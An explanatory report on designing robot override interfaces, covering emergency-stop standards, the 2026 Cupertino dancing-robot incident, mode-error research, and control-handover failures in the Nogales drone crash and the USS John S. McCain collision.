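# Interface design for human override in robots: showing control mode, system state and command acknowledgment

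## What an emergency stop does and what its user must be able to see

Human override lets a person take control of a robot from its program or halt the robot. The familiar control on a factory arm is a red mushroom-shaped button. On drones, delivery robots and humanoids, it may be a switch on a hand-held controller or a button in a phone app. A stop that works electrically can still fail the person who needs it, because that person also has to know what the robot is doing, whether the device in hand commands that particular robot, and whether pressing it had any effect. The operator gets this information from the interface, which includes the lights, screens, sounds and switch positions that indicate the robot's condition.

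A roughly two-minute video that spread in March 2026 illustrates most of the problem. It shows a humanoid robot dancing at a branch of Haidilao, a hot pot chain, in Cupertino, California. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the robot waves its arms and kicks its legs, gets too close to diners and begins slapping a table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tries to pull it away but can't. Two more join in, and the robot keeps marching in place while they hold it. It finally freezes in the middle of a dance move. During the struggle, one worker also uses a phone. Tangermann's *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant, Dragged Away by Staff* describes an employee holding the robot by the scruff of the neck while presumably searching its app for the controls. According to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts in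 Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026), the worker repeatedly tries to shut it off through the app.

An employee blamed human error. The robot was going through its normal greeting and dance when someone accidentally activated a more vigorous dance mode, according to the Mercury News account retold in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026). The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* quotes the employee as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". The only damage was a few spilled sauces. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company said that the movements were preprogrammed, that a guest had asked to have the robot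 nearer the table, and that the limited space affected its performance.

The employee emphasizes that the robot ran the wrong routine, while the company emphasizes that it was in the wrong place, but both accounts can be true. In both, the robot was carrying out a person's command. A self-monitoring system would have had no fault to detect, so the people in the room had to end the dance.

It is unconfirmed whether the Cupertino staff had a stop button. According to eWeek, an NBC analyst said on air that the robot had to have a kill switch, but the analyst seems to have assumed this from how companies build such machines, not observed it on this one. The American Bazaar reports that the robot appears to be an X2, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall and 35 kilograms from the Chinese company AgiBot, and that the staff may not have known how to work its kill switch. The X2's manual is a good guide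 to how a robot of this kind stops, but a much weaker guide to what the staff had, since neither the model nor the stop button is confirmed.

### The definition in ISO 13850

In the standard definition, from the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), an emergency stop is a function that a single human action starts, and that serves to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. The function includes the button, which is the emergency stop device, as well as the parts of the control system that process its signal and the parts that act on the motors. The user operates only the button and has to trust that the other parts work.

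ISO requires the emergency stop function to be available and operational at all times. It must override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once someone has triggered it, no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the stop, which on an ordinary button means unlatching it. The reset must not start the machine. Starting requires a further command, because the person who unlatches the button may not be able to see a colleague who is still within reach of the machine.

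ISO also requires the design to let a person decide to press the button without considering the consequences. Someone who first has to work out whether the stop will drop a load or pin a co-worker will hesitate. ISO makes the designer responsible for thinking through those consequences and for ensuring that hazardous motion ends without new hazards or further action by the user.

ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids using it to replace them. This makes sense because an emergency stop does nothing until someone notices the danger and reaches the device. In a restaurant, the other safeguard would be distance. In its 2025 user manual for the X2, AgiBot asks users to keep at least one metre around the robot clear of people and objects whenever it plays a stored performance. A working stop button in Cupertino would probably have shortened the episode,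 but it would not have made up for the lack of clearance.

ISO calls the portion of machinery that a given emergency stop button stops its span of control. By default, this is the whole machine. A designer may divide a line of linked machines into several spans, for example where stopping everything at once would create additional hazards. The basic standard then requires that the user be able to identify which span belongs to which button, so it already includes a requirement about what the user can see. The standard covers nearly all machines, except hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Where a standard for a particular type of machine, such as robots, differs from it, the more specific standard takes precedence.

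### Stop categories

Halting a machine and cutting its power are separate events, and engineers classify stops by how they combine the two.

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once. The machine coasts, falls or comes to rest on its mechanical brakes.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on, so that the motors actively hold position.

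An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1, and the category is chosen by risk assessment. A heavy arm moving fast may stop more predictably if its motors first slow it along its planned path, which favours category 1. Category 0 is better where any delay in removing power is dangerous. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses in production but not emergency stops, because a motor that still has power can move again after a stray command or a fault.

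Cutting power suits machines that stay put without it, but a legged robot needs its motors to stand. AgiBot says that when a user triggers the X2's emergency stop, all the joints lose force and the robot collapses. The company recommends a protective frame and tells users to use the function only in emergencies. Rainbow Robotics uses a gentler method on its legged robot, the RBQ. The emergency stop button on the robot's rear switches every joint to what the company calls high damping, in which the legs resist being moved but accept no commands. The robot may then settle to the ground under its own weight. It does not stop instantly, and in its *Emergency Stop Procedures* Rainbow Robotics advises users to assume a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors.

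AgiBot's instructions fit poorly with ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing. A waiter holding a flailing 35-kilogram humanoid between two occupied tables has to consider where it will land. The same limp state is also a normal step in shutting the robot down, and part of the warning seems intended for people who might select it casually while the robot is standing. But the robot still falls, so an operator who has read the manual has a reason to hesitate that an operator of a bolted-down arm does not.

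### Four kinds of stop

People use the word "stop" for several things that differ in who starts them and in what it takes to undo them.

| Kind of stop | Who or what starts it | Power to the motors afterwards | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person, by one action | Off | A deliberate reset, then a separate start command |
| Protective stop | The robot's own safety system, for example after contact with a person | Off, or on under monitoring | A reset, or in some designs the end of the condition that caused it |
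| Ordinary stop | A person or the program, in the course of work | Usually on | The next start command |
| Stop command in an app | A person tapping a phone or tablet | Depends on the robot's software | Depends on the robot's software |

Rainbow Robotics says the RBQ may stop or cut motor power automatically when it detects a fall, its battery is low, it receives a stop command from the app, or it receives an interrupt signal during an automatic mission. Someone who finds the robot motionless cannot tell from its posture alone which of these happened, and whether it is safe to approach depends on the cause.

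The app command is the one users are most likely to mistake for an emergency stop, partly because of the labels. AgiBot's app has an "Emergency Stop Mode" button in the upper left of the screen, but the mode takes effect only after a second confirmation. A phone may also be locked, out of battery or disconnected from the robot. Under ISO's definition, an emergency stop must take a single action and always be available, so a button like this does not qualify, whatever its label. Requiring confirmation delays the stop in an emergency, though it makes sense for starting motion, as when the same app asks for a second tap before it plays a stored performance.

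The X2's hand-held remote, a game-console controller, comes closer. Pressing three of its buttons together (L1, R1 and Create) puts the robot into the emergency stop from any other mode. Whether a three-button combination counts as a single action is debatable, but the more practical objection is that people who have not learned the combination will not find it. Tangermann reports that viewers of the Cupertino video made a similar point, asking why the robot had no big red button on its back.

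### Five questions for the operator

To use a stop well, and to act safely afterwards, an operator needs answers to five questions:

1. Which control mode is active, and so what will the robot do next?
2. Who is in command, or which control station?
3. Is this stop device live, meaning powered, connected and assigned to this robot?
4. Did the stop take effect?
5. Can the robot move again, and what would make it do so?

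The answers come from different parts of the system. The task software usually holds the control mode. The answer about command depends on how the robot ranks its control stations, and the answer about the stop device depends on a cable or a radio link. Only the motors and brakes, or sensors that monitor them, can confirm whether the stop took effect. The last answer depends on the safety controller, the separate part of the control system that carries out stops, and on any commands still waiting in the task software. A single green light cannot convey all this, and a display can be right about one answer and wrong about another.

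None of the press accounts describes what was on the worker's phone in Cupertino. The claims below about the staff are therefore inferences. They draw on the X2's manual and assume, without proof, that the robot was an X2.

The mode question is the best supported of the five because, by the employee's account, somebody started an energetic routine without meaning to. That person did not know what the robot was about to do, and the colleagues who ran over may not have known either. They could see that the robot was dancing, but nothing in the reports suggests that it displayed the routine's name or duration.

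There is much less evidence about how the staff tried to command the robot. SFist and Ngo mention an app, while The Daily Beast describes employees fumbling with a remote control. If the staff used both, they had a problem they might not have noticed, because the X2 gives the remote priority over the app, and the app priority over voice. AgiBot advises users to keep these priorities in mind to avoid conflicts, but that would have been very hard for three people wrestling with the robot.

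The repeated attempts to shut the robot off bear on both the third and the fourth question. They are equally consistent with the app having lost its connection and with the worker having been on the wrong screen, missed a confirmation prompt, or sent a valid command that the robot would obey only at the end of a movement. Each of these calls for a different response, such as reconnecting, tapping once more, waiting, or giving up on the phone and finding the remote. A user who cannot tell them apart will probably just press again. eWeek favours a more ordinary explanation, that the staff had not learned how to turn the robot off. Training would help with that, but ISO requires a single action and constant availability in large part so that a frightened person needs very little training.

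The fifth question concerns how the dance ended. KTVU describes the robot as freezing in place once staff had deactivated it, but an X2 in its emergency stop would have gone limp. If this was an X2, its motors were probably still holding the pose, and some other command or the end of the routine had halted it with the power on. Three people would then have had their hands on a robot that could move again, and they could not have known this from its posture.

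Users face the same uncertainty when they release a stop. On the RBQ, the user twists the button back to its original position, then separately commands the robot to take up its stance. On the X2, pressing L2 and X together cancels the emergency stop and also moves the joints into a held posture. AgiBot's manual describes that posture as sitting in one passage and standing in another.

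## How hidden control modes cause errors, and displays that prevent them

A robot's control mode determines how it responds to an input, so an operator who is mistaken about the mode can get the wrong result even after doing everything else correctly. Psychologists call this a mode error and first described it in people using text editors and photocopiers. It became a serious concern in aviation once autopilots began changing modes on their own.

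### The right action in the wrong mode

The psychologist Donald Norman developed the idea of the mode error while studying slips, which are actions people perform without intending to. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including pilot errors. In Norman's account, a mode error occurs when someone misjudges the situation and does something that would suit the situation they think they are in. For example, one experimental text editor used the same keys to enter text and to issue commands. Typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and made it impossible to undo the damage.

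People rarely check a machine's mode before a routine task. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, observed that people using an office photocopier checked its settings mainly before unusual jobs. Otherwise they assumed it was in its default state, and they were often wrong. Stopping is one of the most routine robot commands, so operators probably won't check the mode before giving it, even when they are calm.

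*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, attributes mode errors to a user losing track of the mode combined with a machine responding differently to the same input in different modes. A designer can therefore make the mode easier to see, or make the response the same in every mode. Norman (1989) emphasized making the mode visible, and argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the trouble with automation is poor design, especially inadequate feedback, rather than the automation itself. One of his design rules, listed in *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, is that a display should show the system's state unambiguously and make the available options clear.

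The text editor stayed in one mode until the user changed it, but an autopilot may change modes because the aircraft has reached a certain altitude, or as a side effect of another setting. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied airline pilots working with flight management systems, the computers that steer an aircraft along a programmed route. They argued that such autonomous machines produce new kinds of mode error, in which a pilot may not understand how the system got into its current mode.

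*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes two aviation cases. In one, the captain of an MD-88 airliner set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. Adjusting the climb rate then disarmed the levelling-off function without the captain's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past that height. The other is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The "3.3" on the display was accurate, but it could mean either an angle or a vertical speed, and the autopilot was in the mode where it meant 3,300 feet per minute. The crew could not see the ground at night in poor weather, and 87 people died.

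### When knowing the machine is not enough

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) uses an incident that happened to Degani to show why better training sometimes cannot prevent mode errors.

Driving in slow highway traffic on a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at about 60 for some 10 miles. The cruise control stayed engaged, but nothing in the car indicated this and he forgot about it. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and slow for the curve at the end. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car surged. He lost control as the car entered the intersection, which was empty.

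Andre and Degani argue that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its modes, the ability to sense the events that change them, and a way to keep track of the current mode. They add that the display should show the current mode so that nobody has to remember it. In Degani's car, the controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and temporarily overridden. When the driver lifts the pedal, the car keeps slowing in the first case and holds its speed in the second. A driver who understood the system perfectly but had forgotten the last button press could not have predicted which would happen.

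A robot can easily have the same structure. Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer a delivery robot around a spill, and the robot keeps its old destination in memory. When the operator lets go of the joystick, the robot may stop or start driving there again. If the screen looks the same either way, training won't help the operator predict which it will do.

### Mode confusion as a broken expectation

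Bredereke and Lankenau give a more exact account, which covers machines that share control with a person. A mode confusion occurs when the observed behaviour of the machine departs from the user's mental model of it. They treat the machine as the user perceives it (P) and the machine as the user expects it (E) as two processes, each of which can go through certain sequences of events. A *trace* is one such sequence. A *failure* is a trace paired with a set of events that the process may refuse to perform afterwards. There is no mode confusion as long as

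traces(P) ⊆ traces(E) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(E),

where both sides include only events that matter for safety.

The first condition means the machine never does anything the user has ruled out. A robot that drives off after a stop command violates it. The second means the machine always does what the user is counting on, so a robot that ignores the stop command and keeps going violates the second condition.

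The conditions require the machine's behavior to fall within what the user expects, but the user does not need to know exactly what it will do. For example, someone who knows that a robot takes between one and three seconds to halt will not be confused by any stopping time in that range.

The definition also explains why mode confusions are hard to notice. In a small example with invented machines, Bredereke and Lankenau show the real mode diverging from the one the operator imagines at the second input, while the outputs still match the operator's expectations until the fourth. Until then, the operator sees no sign of trouble and may be quite confident.

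They classify mode confusions by cause, and the classes suggest different remedies:

- **Wrong knowledge.** The user believes something false about how the machine works. Complete, explicit documentation and training help here.
- **Wrong simplification.** The user knows the machine well enough but, when concentrating on safety, leaves out something that matters. Manuals that mark the safety-relevant behaviour separately make this less likely.
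- **Missed observation.** An event happens that the user cannot see or hear, or does not consciously register. The remedy is a signal that the user will notice.
- **Faulty tracking.** The user's model is correct, but the user loses their place in it, as Degani did. Fewer hidden choices by the software leave less to keep track of.

Their test case was Rolland, a motorized wheelchair with distance sensors that shares control between its user and its software. The user steers with a joystick, but if an obstacle is in the chair's path, the software may brake or steer around it without being asked. In an earlier design, the chair would go around an obstacle and then continue on the wrong heading, because the user had not noticed the mode change and was still holding the joystick in the same position. The designers made the chair steer back to its original heading by itself, so the user's unchanged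 input became correct again.

Another problem, which was harder to remove, occurs when the chair turns. Its rear swings outward and can hit things beside it that are behind the user's head. The software detects the obstacle and intervenes, but the user sees a clear path and a chair that brakes for no apparent reason. Bredereke and Lankenau propose a light that is on whenever the software is avoiding an obstacle or steering back. The light would show the user when the software is steering, but not where the obstacle is.

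An automated search of their model found another confusion, in which the user wrongly believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. That user was Lankenau himself, a developer of the chair who had read its source code, so a restaurant worker could certainly make a similar mistake about a robot. The case is better evidence of how confusions arise than of how well the light works, because it involves only one person and Bredereke and Lankenau do not report trying the light with wheelchair users.

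### A Stop button with three meanings

In an invented example built from plausible parts, a delivery robot carries trays around a hospital, and staff control it from a tablet with a single large button labelled "Stop". In teleoperation, when someone is driving the robot by joystick, the button sets its speed to zero. In autonomous mode, the button cancels only the current task, and the robot goes on to the next one. When the robot is paused, the button resumes its work. The only status on the screen is "Connected".

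A worker who sees the robot heading for a patient will probably press the button twice.

| Mode before the first press | First press | Second press | Where this leaves the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The speed goes to zero and the robot halts | Nothing changes | Still, until someone moves the joystick |
| Autonomous, with several tasks waiting | The robot drops the current delivery and sets off on the next | The robot drops that one too and sets off on the one after | Moving, towards a place the worker did not choose |
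| Paused during autonomous work | The robot resumes its delivery | The robot drops the delivery and sets off on the next task | Moving, although it was still before the worker touched the button |

The "Connected" status is accurate in every row but doesn't help the worker. The danger is unintended, since each of the button's functions has a sensible purpose. A joystick driver wants the robot to halt, a dispatcher wants to skip a delivery that has gone wrong, and combining pause and resume in one button saves space on a small screen. But a worker who has only used the joystick will reasonably have learned that "Stop" stops the robot and that pressing it again does no harm, which is false in the other two modes.

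There are at least two ways a worker could press "Stop" while the robot is already paused. The worker may be about to reach under the robot and want to make sure it stays still. Or the robot may detect the patient and pause by itself just as the worker's finger comes down, so the press sends it forward again. Even a perfect mode display would not prevent the second error, because the worker could have correctly read "Autonomous" half a second earlier.

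The "Stop" button therefore has to be redesigned to do the same thing in every mode, which is to halt the robot and keep it halted. Further presses have no effect, so pressing "Stop" repeatedly cannot start motion. Engineers call such a command idempotent, which also helps when a weak wireless link delivers the same message twice. While the stop is in force, the robot ignores the joystick and starts no task from its list. A separate reset releases the stop without moving the robot, and a "Resume" button elsewhere on the screen becomes active only after that reset. Skipping a delivery has its own button, labelled "Skip this delivery".

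This follows ISO 13850's rules on resetting, although a button on a tablet still does not qualify as an emergency stop. With the redesign, an accidental press leaves the robot standing, perhaps in a doorway, until someone attends to it. That seems a minor drawback for a tray carrier.

After the redesign, the button does what a worker would most simply assume it does. Like the wheelchair's steering-back feature, this prevents a mode error even if nobody notices the mode. The worker still needs to know the mode for other reasons, such as predicting whether the joystick will respond or what the robot will do after someone presses "Resume". The display should therefore replace "Connected" with a line such as "Autonomous: delivering to Ward 3", which changes to "Stopped. Reset before resuming" when someone presses the button.

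### Experiments on mode feedback

The best controlled evidence on how to make a mode noticeable comes from text editing. In 1986 Andrew Monk tested keystroke sounds that differed by mode. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) reports that the sounds reduced mode errors by a third. Monk argued for sound on the grounds that people do not constantly look at the display while they work.

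A sound that plays with each keystroke tells the user the mode only once they have acted. Sellen and colleagues call this reactive feedback. Proactive feedback, such as a continuous tone, tells the user the mode beforehand. The difference matters more with a robot than in a text editor, because the first wrong press may injure someone rather than type a stray letter or two.

Their own first experiment compared two kinds of proactive feedback. The participants were 12 experienced users of vi, a text editor with a reputation for mode errors, and 12 people who had never used it. They had to move through a text and insert a string of letters after every capitalized word. Every few seconds a second computer beeped until they turned to it and clicked a number, which made it easy to forget the editor's mode. Participants switched to typing either by pressing a key or by holding down a foot pedal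 for as long as they typed. In half the conditions, the whole screen also turned dark pink during typing. Every participant worked under all four conditions.

Both the pedal and the pink screen significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, while the screen colour accounted for 4.1% to 4.8%. The pedal also helped people return to the text faster after an interruption, but the colour did not, even though it filled the screen. For experts who were using the pedal, the colour added no further benefit. Sellen and colleagues caution that the comparison depends partly on their choice of pedal and colour, and that a flashing screen might have done better.

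An experiment with 15 experienced users tested whether the pedal helped simply because it used the foot and left the hands free. They worked with the keys, the held pedal, and a latching pedal that changed the mode at each tap. The held pedal led to significantly fewer mode errors than either alternative, and on the stricter count the latching pedal was no better than the keys. The benefit therefore came from having to hold the mode in place, because the physical effort made the mode hard to overlook.

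The two counts differed because experts often pressed the Escape key an extra time to make sure they had left typing mode. This is harmless in vi, and the stricter count ignored it. They could not do this with the latching pedal, because an extra tap would have switched the mode back. The invented Stop button has the same fault. Pressing again is a sensible precaution for people who are unsure of the mode, but it is hazardous when the button alternates between two functions, because the second press reverses the first.

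Factory robots already use held controls. On many pendants, the arm moves in manual mode only while the operator keeps an enabling switch pressed. The switch is mainly there to stop the arm if the operator lets go, but the experiments suggest a second benefit, since the operator can also feel that the robot is in manual mode. However, nobody can hold a switch through an eight-hour autonomous shift, and Sellen and colleagues recommend held controls for modes that are frequent and brief. They also counted 18 cases in which users of the held pedal typed a fraction of a second too early or too late, against 2 with the latching pedal. In a text editor these mistimings lose a letter, but a robot's designer would want to make sure that they can only ever delay motion.

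The experiments are more than 30 years old and participants risked only typing errors, so the ranking of pedal over colour might not apply to a worker standing next to a machine. The finding about holding seems more likely to apply, since it depends on how people sense the position of their own limbs.

### Text, colour, sound, selectors and screen layouts

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) found much less research on robotics than on aviation or automated driving. The reviewers screened 1,051 academic papers published since 2011 and kept 103, of which 45 concerned aviation, 42 automated driving and only 16 human-robot interaction. They were surprised to find so few on human-robot interaction and suspect that their search terms may have missed some. They also left out manuals and commercial products, so the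 review does not describe what robot makers install.

Of the 16 robotics papers, 9 described displays that named the mode in words, 4 used flashing, colour changes or other eye-catching cues, 4 combined cues for several senses, and 2 used icons or other graphics. The labels, which included "inspection", "supervised", "supervisory" and "autonomous mode", followed no common vocabulary, so someone moving from one robot to another could not safely assume that similar words meant similar behaviour. Where people worked close to the robot, the displays were often just buttons with a coloured light for on and off.

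The main kinds of indicator have different weaknesses, so which one suits a robot depends largely on where its operator is looking.

| Indicator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Can name the mode and its consequences exactly | Someone has to look at it and read it, and a short code leaves the consequences to memory |
| Colour or light | Visible at a glance and from a distance | People can overlook it, and must have learned what the colour means |
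| Sound | Reaches someone who is looking elsewhere | Noise can mask it, and frequent sounds become annoying |
| Physical selector | The operator can see or feel its position without a screen | Its position becomes false if software or another control station changes the mode |
| Distinct screen layout | Can show what the next input will do | Works only for the person looking at the screen |

Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that existing indicators are often too simple for the machines they describe, but that designers have good reason to hesitate before adding to them. In a cockpit full of displays, any extra cue can cause confusion or overload, whichever sense it uses. Pilots rejected sound as a main channel. Vibration was effective but could become frustrating because it was imprecise, and in one driving study steering wheel vibration made drivers respond worse. In another driving study,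 even a sound combined with a dashboard symbol did not communicate the mode well enough.

The reviewers see some promise in software that predicts conflicts between a person and a machine, which would let designers keep the permanent display simple. They expect it to work better in warehouses than in traffic, and they don't expect it to replace indicators entirely. A simpler way to reduce the load is to make fewer functions depend on the mode. For example, if "Stop" works the same way in every mode, the display doesn't need to show what it does in each one.

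There is no direct way to measure whether someone is aware of a robot's control mode. Eye tracking can show that a person looked at an indicator, but not that they registered what it showed or understood what that implied. Claims that one indicator produces better awareness than another therefore usually rest on reaction times or on questionnaires about related matters, such as workload.

A physical selector, such as a key switch turned to "Manual", is hard to misread, but it shows the mode someone requested. This is the actual mode only if nothing else can change it. In Degani's car, the switch positions were identical in two different modes. The risk grows with more than one control station. Mismatches or misunderstandings between stations contributed to the loss of a Predator drone in 2006 and to the collision of the destroyer John S. McCain in 2017. A selector works best when it is the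 only means of changing the mode. Otherwise, the robot also needs an indicator driven by the software actually in control.

The most developed example of distinct layouts is the interface described in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018). It let people with profound motor impairments control a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, through an ordinary web browser. The robot had 20 controllable joints and other movements, but users had only a cursor and one button, which they operated with head trackers, eye trackers, voice control or whatever device they normally used. The interface therefore needed modes to determine whether a click turned the robot's head, drove its base or moved a gripper.

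Grice and Kemp showed the control mode by changing the cursor and graphics over the live camera picture, instead of relying on a label. In looking mode, the cursor became a pair of eyeballs. In driving mode, lines on the floor traced the path the robot would take. The user clicked on a disk drawn around the gripper to position a hand, and on coloured arrows around the wrist to rotate it. When the cursor rested on a hand control, a transparent yellow gripper appeared where the real one would go. After a click, a green one marked the goal until the real gripper arrived.

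The yellow gripper is what Sellen and colleagues call proactive feedback, and it is more informative than a mode name because it shows what a particular click will do. The design also limited the damage from mode errors, because the robot drove only while the user held the button down and moved one step at a time in the other modes. The largest gripper step was 25 centimetres.

Fifteen people with profound motor impairments used the system remotely, after an average of 72 minutes of training and practice. Twelve fetched a water bottle and brought its straw to a mannequin's mouth. On a clinical test of arm function with a maximum of 57 points, their median score rose from 3 with their own arms to 17 with the robot. People could therefore learn an interface with many modes fairly quickly. However, Grice and Kemp did not count mode errors separately or compare their layouts with a plainer screen,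 so the results do not establish how much the distinct layouts helped. Their users were also looking at a screen and working slowly, at over four minutes per test item, unlike a bystander who has to stop a robot in a restaurant.

*I'm Not in the Mode to Help* (2020) deals with a more closely related situation. This short paper discusses displays that combine several senses to communicate a robot's level of autonomy to someone busy with a demanding task. It was groundwork for studies with teams of people and robots. For now, the evidence for any particular indicator on a robot comes mostly from text editors, cars and aircraft.

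### What to display when a learned policy chooses the actions

Mode labels require somebody to have defined the modes. A stored dance routine is easy to label because its designer knows its length and reach in advance, so the screen could show its name, the time remaining and the clearance it needs. It is harder to label a learned policy, which is a neural network trained to turn camera images, often together with an instruction in words, directly into movements. Labeling a robot under such a policy "Autonomous" is accurate but not much more useful than labeling it "Connected". The older research offers some guidance on what should replace that label, but does not settle the question.

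Bredereke and Lankenau advise designers to avoid choices that the user cannot predict and, where software does make a choice, to signal which one it made. This was simple on the wheelchair because obstacle avoidance was a separate routine and a light could be wired to it. A learned policy may contain no such routine. The robot can go from reaching for a cup to backing away from a person without any software variable switching between named modes. A designer could train a second program to describe what the policy is doing, or train the policy to output a description along with its movements. But either description can be wrong, and an operator who relies on a wrong one may be worse off than with none.

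It therefore seems sensible for the display to show forecasts of what the policy will do separately from constraints that the rest of the system enforces regardless of the policy's choices, such as a speed limit or a boundary around the work area.

A label for the enforced part might read: "Robot is choosing its own movements. Task: clear table 4. Stays inside the marked area, up to 0.5 metres per second. Joystick off." The label doesn't specify the next movement, but this is not a fault by Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, because an operator who expects any movement within those limits will not be confused by one. The statement has to be true, though, so the limits must come from the safety controller or another component that can overrule the policy. A limit that appears only in the policy's instructions is a prediction, because the policy might not follow it.

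Such a broad expectation is tiring to maintain because the operator has to allow for many possible movements at once. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that tracking alternatives quickly exceeds what people can handle. The forecast can narrow these possibilities. It could be a transparent outline of where the arm or base is about to go, modeled on Grice and Kemp's yellow gripper. Their preview was reliable because the user had chosen the movement. Many learned policies compute a short sequence of movements at a time, which a display could show, but the next camera image may change everything beyond that sequence. The outline should therefore extend only as far as the movements the robot has already computed, and should look different from the boundary the system enforces.

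The limits and the forecast also belong in different formats. The limits rarely change, so they can be shown as text that an operator reads before approaching. A forecast that changes every second would be unreadable as text and exhausting to listen to, so it is probably best drawn on the camera picture, or projected onto the floor where people without a screen can see it.

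## Showing which person or control station is in command

An operator can read the control mode correctly and still get no response from a robot because another control station is in command. Machines have several stations so that another console can take over if one freezes, an overloaded operator can hand part of the work to a colleague, and a ferry captain can walk to a side panel for a better view of the dock. With an autonomous robot, command also passes between people and software. For example, a remote operator takes over when a delivery robot gets stuck, and the software takes over when a drone loses its radio link.

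The most detailed accounts of such transfers going wrong concern a drone and several ships. Most come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The Nogales drone crash

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. An employee of the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it. Switching control from one console to another had stopped the engine, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency.

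The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever", which did different things depending on which console was in command.

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
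| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The camera lever normally stayed in the middle. If command moved to the second console with the lever still there, the engine would stop. A checklist therefore required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before transferring command.

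Shortly after the pilot began a shift at 3 a.m., a screen on the first console went blank. When it came back, the data from the drone had frozen, according to extracts from the NTSB's factual report in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The pilot told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the ground station. The checklist called for a pilot at each console during a transfer, but the pilot made the switch alone. In a hurry, he skipped the checklist and left the lever in the middle, and the fuel valve closed.

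The pilot noticed the drone was losing height but did not know why. The first console's main display normally included engine readings, which turned red when they fell too low. The second console's main display normally left them out because camera operators did not use them. A lower screen showed engine warnings, but they were mixed in with other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. Every fault set off the same tone, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped.

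The system also gave no warning when a console locked up, so the pilot could not easily tell whether the second console had frozen too. The second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine had he quickly identified the problem. Instead, he shut down the ground data link so that the drone would begin its lost-link procedure, in which it climbs to 15,000 feet and flies a preset route until contact resumes. Without an engine, the drone could only glide, and its software could not reopen the fuel valve. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and further attempts to reach it failed.

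During the transfer, a lever position that someone had set for the camera became an engine command. A warning about moving the lever would not have helped, because the lever did not move during the transfer. The console needed to check the lever's position before accepting command.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and to the absence of a flight instructor, whom the agency's own approval required. It also cited repeated, unresolved console lockups. These findings are reasonable, but a checklist is a weak safeguard for a step that pilots take mainly when their first console has just failed. The same thing had happened in July 2004, when the crew of a Coast Guard-operated Altair, a very similar drone, switched positions and cut off the fuel. The engine stopped, but the crew restarted it.

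A design change proposed after the Nogales crash would have blocked any transfer of control while the lever positions did not match. The NTSB could not assess the change because the agency and General Atomics had not released the details. It therefore recommended preventing inadvertent engine shutdowns without specifying how.

### The John S. McCain collision

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed 10 of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the helmsman believed that the ship had lost its steering, but steering was available throughout, and control of it had moved to the lee helm, the station beside him.

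The touch-screen system on the USS John S McCain allowed steering from five stations. In the normal computer-assisted mode, two people had to act to transfer steering. The captain had ordered backup manual mode, which removed that requirement. Paradies (2017), in *Human Factors Issue in USS John S McCain Crash Not Specifically Identified*, quotes a Navy report as saying that in this mode an offer of control was open at all the other stations. Someone at any of them could take the steering without the helmsman's consent.

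The captain told investigators that backup manual mode gave a more direct connection between the console and the steering, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, also report that he had lost faith in the system after months of mostly false alarms. Neither reason concerned transfers of control, and he gave up the safeguard as a side effect. Miller and colleagues report that the danger was not clear to him or even to the Navy.

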